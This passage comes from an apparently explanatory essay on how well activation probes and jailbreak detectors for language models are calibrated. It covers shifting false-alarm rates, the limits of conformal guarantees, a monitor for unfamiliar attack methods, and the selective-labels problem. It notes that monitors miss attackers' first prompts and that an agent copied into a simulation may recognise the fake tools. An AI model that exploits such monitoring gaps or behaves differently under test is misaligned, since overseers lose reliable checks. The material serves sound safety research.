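| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A threshold estimated from 200 prompts is imprecise, so chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but all eight rates were higher. Real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly's, partly because the probe had learned from other Dolly prompts what harmless prompts look like.

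Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to around 5% or below, but the probe then caught fewer attacks, as the last column shows. Much of its apparent sensitivity had come from a threshold that was too low for real users. With a 1% limit on false alarms, it caught only 19% to 42% of attacks, depending on the model.

A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks of one kind a detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 on attacks against Llama-2 that add a specially built string of text to the request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a threshold with a 5.4% false-alarm rate, and all of them at a threshold with a 7.6% rate.

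These figures are for attack prompts, not harmful responses. The researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labeled harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of giving usable help.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar problem with harmless prompts on alarming subjects. He trained request probes on 450 prompts and tested them on a different collection, flagging every prompt that a probe rated at least 50% likely to be unsafe. Across four models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The false-alarm rate in use would therefore depend heavily on how often people ask about poisons or weapons for good reasons.

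Thresholds chosen for sensitivity didn't carry over either. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in the second. Recalibration could only partly fix this here, because the ranking had also worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84.

A threshold can fail on a new version of the model, as it can on new prompts. Tsatsos applied the probes, unchanged, to models that DeepSeek had made by training the original four on another model's reasoning. The probes still ranked prompts about as well, with the AUROC on the second collection changing by no more than 0.042. But at the original threshold, the share of benign, harmful-sounding prompts that they flagged rose to between 38% and 68%.

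### The limits of conformal guarantees

Conformal guarantees, including the one behind Ashok and May's abstention rule, hold only if new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

The reasoning is short. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compute a p-value for a new prompt *x* from its score and those of *n* calibration prompts:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

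Suppose four of 99 calibration prompts score higher than the new one. The p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. An alarm set to go off at p-values of 0.05 or less will therefore flag 5% of such prompts.

If a new prompt comes from a different source than the calibration prompts, it is no longer equally likely to land in each of the 100 places in the ranking. For example, if the calibration prompts are about recipes and travel plans, a chemistry teacher's questions about explosives might land in the top five half the time. Collecting ten times as many calibration prompts from the same source wouldn't help, because the guarantee would still cover only new prompts from that source.

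Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate. If the rate is 2% for 90% of users and 32% for the other 10%, the overall rate is 5%, so the threshold still meets a 5% limit.

Qian and colleagues suggest using a monitor to detect when the condition fails. The monitor stores calibration prompts from several known attack methods and scores each new attack prompt by how unusual its activations are for each method. For each method, it averages −log *p* over the last ten prompts, where *p* is a prompt's p-value for that method. Prompts from a known method should average about 1 for that method, while ten prompts with p-values of 0.05 would average 3. The monitor raises an alarm when the average is too high for every known method three times in a row.

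This version detected 46% of unfamiliar attack methods, and a version that used the whole history of prompts detected 65%. When the researchers added either monitor to existing jailbreak detectors, the combination flagged 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would have succeeded. But the method needs a series of prompts from the same attacker, so it can't flag the first few.

### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

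Forensic psychologists have disagreed since 2007 about whether even a correct rate for a group can be applied to an individual. In that year, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that actuarial risk estimates are "virtually meaningless" for individuals. For the VRAG's fifth band, they used data in which 35% of 116 people reoffended violently, and they gave a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual.

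Both intervals come from a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson:

[ r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *r* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. Hart and colleagues used *n* = 116 for the group interval. For the individual interval, they kept *r* at 35% but set *n* to 1.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that this step makes no sense. The formula measures how precisely a sample estimates a rate, and the 35% came from 116 people, not one. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean when we know only which band a person falls into. A court that must decide should compare its best estimate with its threshold, even if the estimate is uncertain.

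Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, also concluded that the argument was seriously mistaken. They separate a person's outcome from his risk. The outcome is yes or no, and it depends partly on accidents, such as whether someone insults him when he is drunk and has a weapon at hand. The risk is the chance of violence over all the ways his life might go. A group's risk is then the average of its members' risks:

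R_group = average of R_i over all members i

A card game example from Hart and colleagues shows the confusion. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Hart and colleagues gave an interval of 12% to 99% for winning a single deal, but to anyone who knows the deck, the chance is exactly 75% and only the result is uncertain.

*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) uses a bet to illustrate the VRAG data. Two sisters draw pennies from nine jars and bet on where each coin was minted. The number of Denver coins drawn from each jar matches the number of reoffenders in one of the nine VRAG bands. If about 17% of the coins drawn from the fourth jar were minted in Denver, a ticket that pays $1 for a Denver coin is worth about 17 cents on the next draw. A bettor who thought the chance could be anything from 1% to 86% might pay 50 cents for that ticket, and would lose about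 33 cents on average.

The statisticians are right about the formula and about decisions, but Hart and colleagues had a reasonable underlying worry that people in the same band may differ in risk. In a band with a 35% rate, everyone could have a 35% risk, or half could have a 10% risk and half a 60% risk. A single set of outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because each person lives through the follow-up period only once.

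Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers defining the probability of a one-off event as an average over repetitions of the same history. He finds this closer to science fiction than to science, because nobody can observe these hypothetical repetitions. He concludes that the concept of individual risk remains deeply problematic, though people can still use it in practice.

### Running one prompt a hundred times

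A researcher can actually run a language model on the same prompt a hundred times, as Larsen did on a smaller scale, and count the harmful responses. If 35 are harmful, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 26% to 45%. This interval applies to the risk of that individual prompt because all 100 outcomes come from it. With 1,000 runs and the same share of harmful responses, the interval narrows to between 32% and 38%.

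Running each prompt many times reveals errors that an ordinary calibration test misses. Suppose a probe gives each of 200 prompts a 35% chance of harm, and about 70 of them lead to harm when each runs once. The probe looks well calibrated. But if half of the prompts lead to harm 10% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, the probe has missed a large difference in risk that only repeated runs can show.

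Gao's agent test suggests that such mixtures are common. Of the 82 cases, 31 were harmful in some recorded runs and safe in others, 44 were safe in every run, and 7 were harmful in every run.

A measured rate applies only to one version of the model, one set of sampling settings and, as Angell and colleagues' results show, one exact wording of the prompt. A hundred runs are too few to measure rare harm, since seeing no harmful responses is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. Running an agent again also requires restoring its files, messages and web pages to their original state, which is easy in a test but often impossible in real use.

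### When alarms hide the outcomes

An operator who acts on alarms starts to lose the evidence needed to check them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision to act determines which cases have an observed outcome.

The invented probe from the opening section flags 240 of 1,000 responses, 160 of them harmful. If the operator blocks all 240 before the model writes them, the model writes only the other 760, of which 40 are harmful. The operator sees a harm rate of about 5% instead of 20%. Nobody can calculate the probe's sensitivity, false-alarm rate or positive predictive value, because each requires the number of blocked responses that would have been harmful. Counting every block as a success would make the predictive value 100% by definition.

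Retraining a probe only on the 760 responses can make it worse, because they contain few examples of the harm that the old probe caught, and the new one may stop recognizing it. Blocking also affects later behavior. A user whose request is blocked may reword it or give up, and an agent halted at the first alarm can't make further attempts that could have set off more alarms. Gao warns that rates from uninterrupted runs don't apply to a monitor that halts agents this way, which would need its own test.

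When a judge detains someone as dangerous, nobody learns whether that person would have been violent if released. Courts can't avoid this problem, but a model's operator has better options for dealing with it.

The simplest check is to record the probe's scores for a while without acting on them, before using it to block anything. This shows how the probe performs on real prompts, but the probe doesn't protect users during the trial, and the results go out of date as users and models change.

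After the probe begins blocking responses, the operator can let the model finish a random sample of them without showing them to the user, and have a judge model label them. If the operator samples 24 of 240 blocked responses and 16 are harmful, each represents ten blocked responses, so the estimate is 160 harmful responses in total. With only 24 labels, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 112 to 197. The operator can estimate the harm that the probe missed in the same way, by sampling unflagged responses, but that sample has to be much larger when such harm is rare.

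Predictions about agents are harder to check because the harm comes from their actions. An operator can't let a blocked agent send the payroll file just to find out whether it would have. The operator can copy the agent's state into a simulation with fake tools and let the copy continue there, but the simulation may leave out something that would have changed the agent's choice, or the copy may recognize that the tools are fake.
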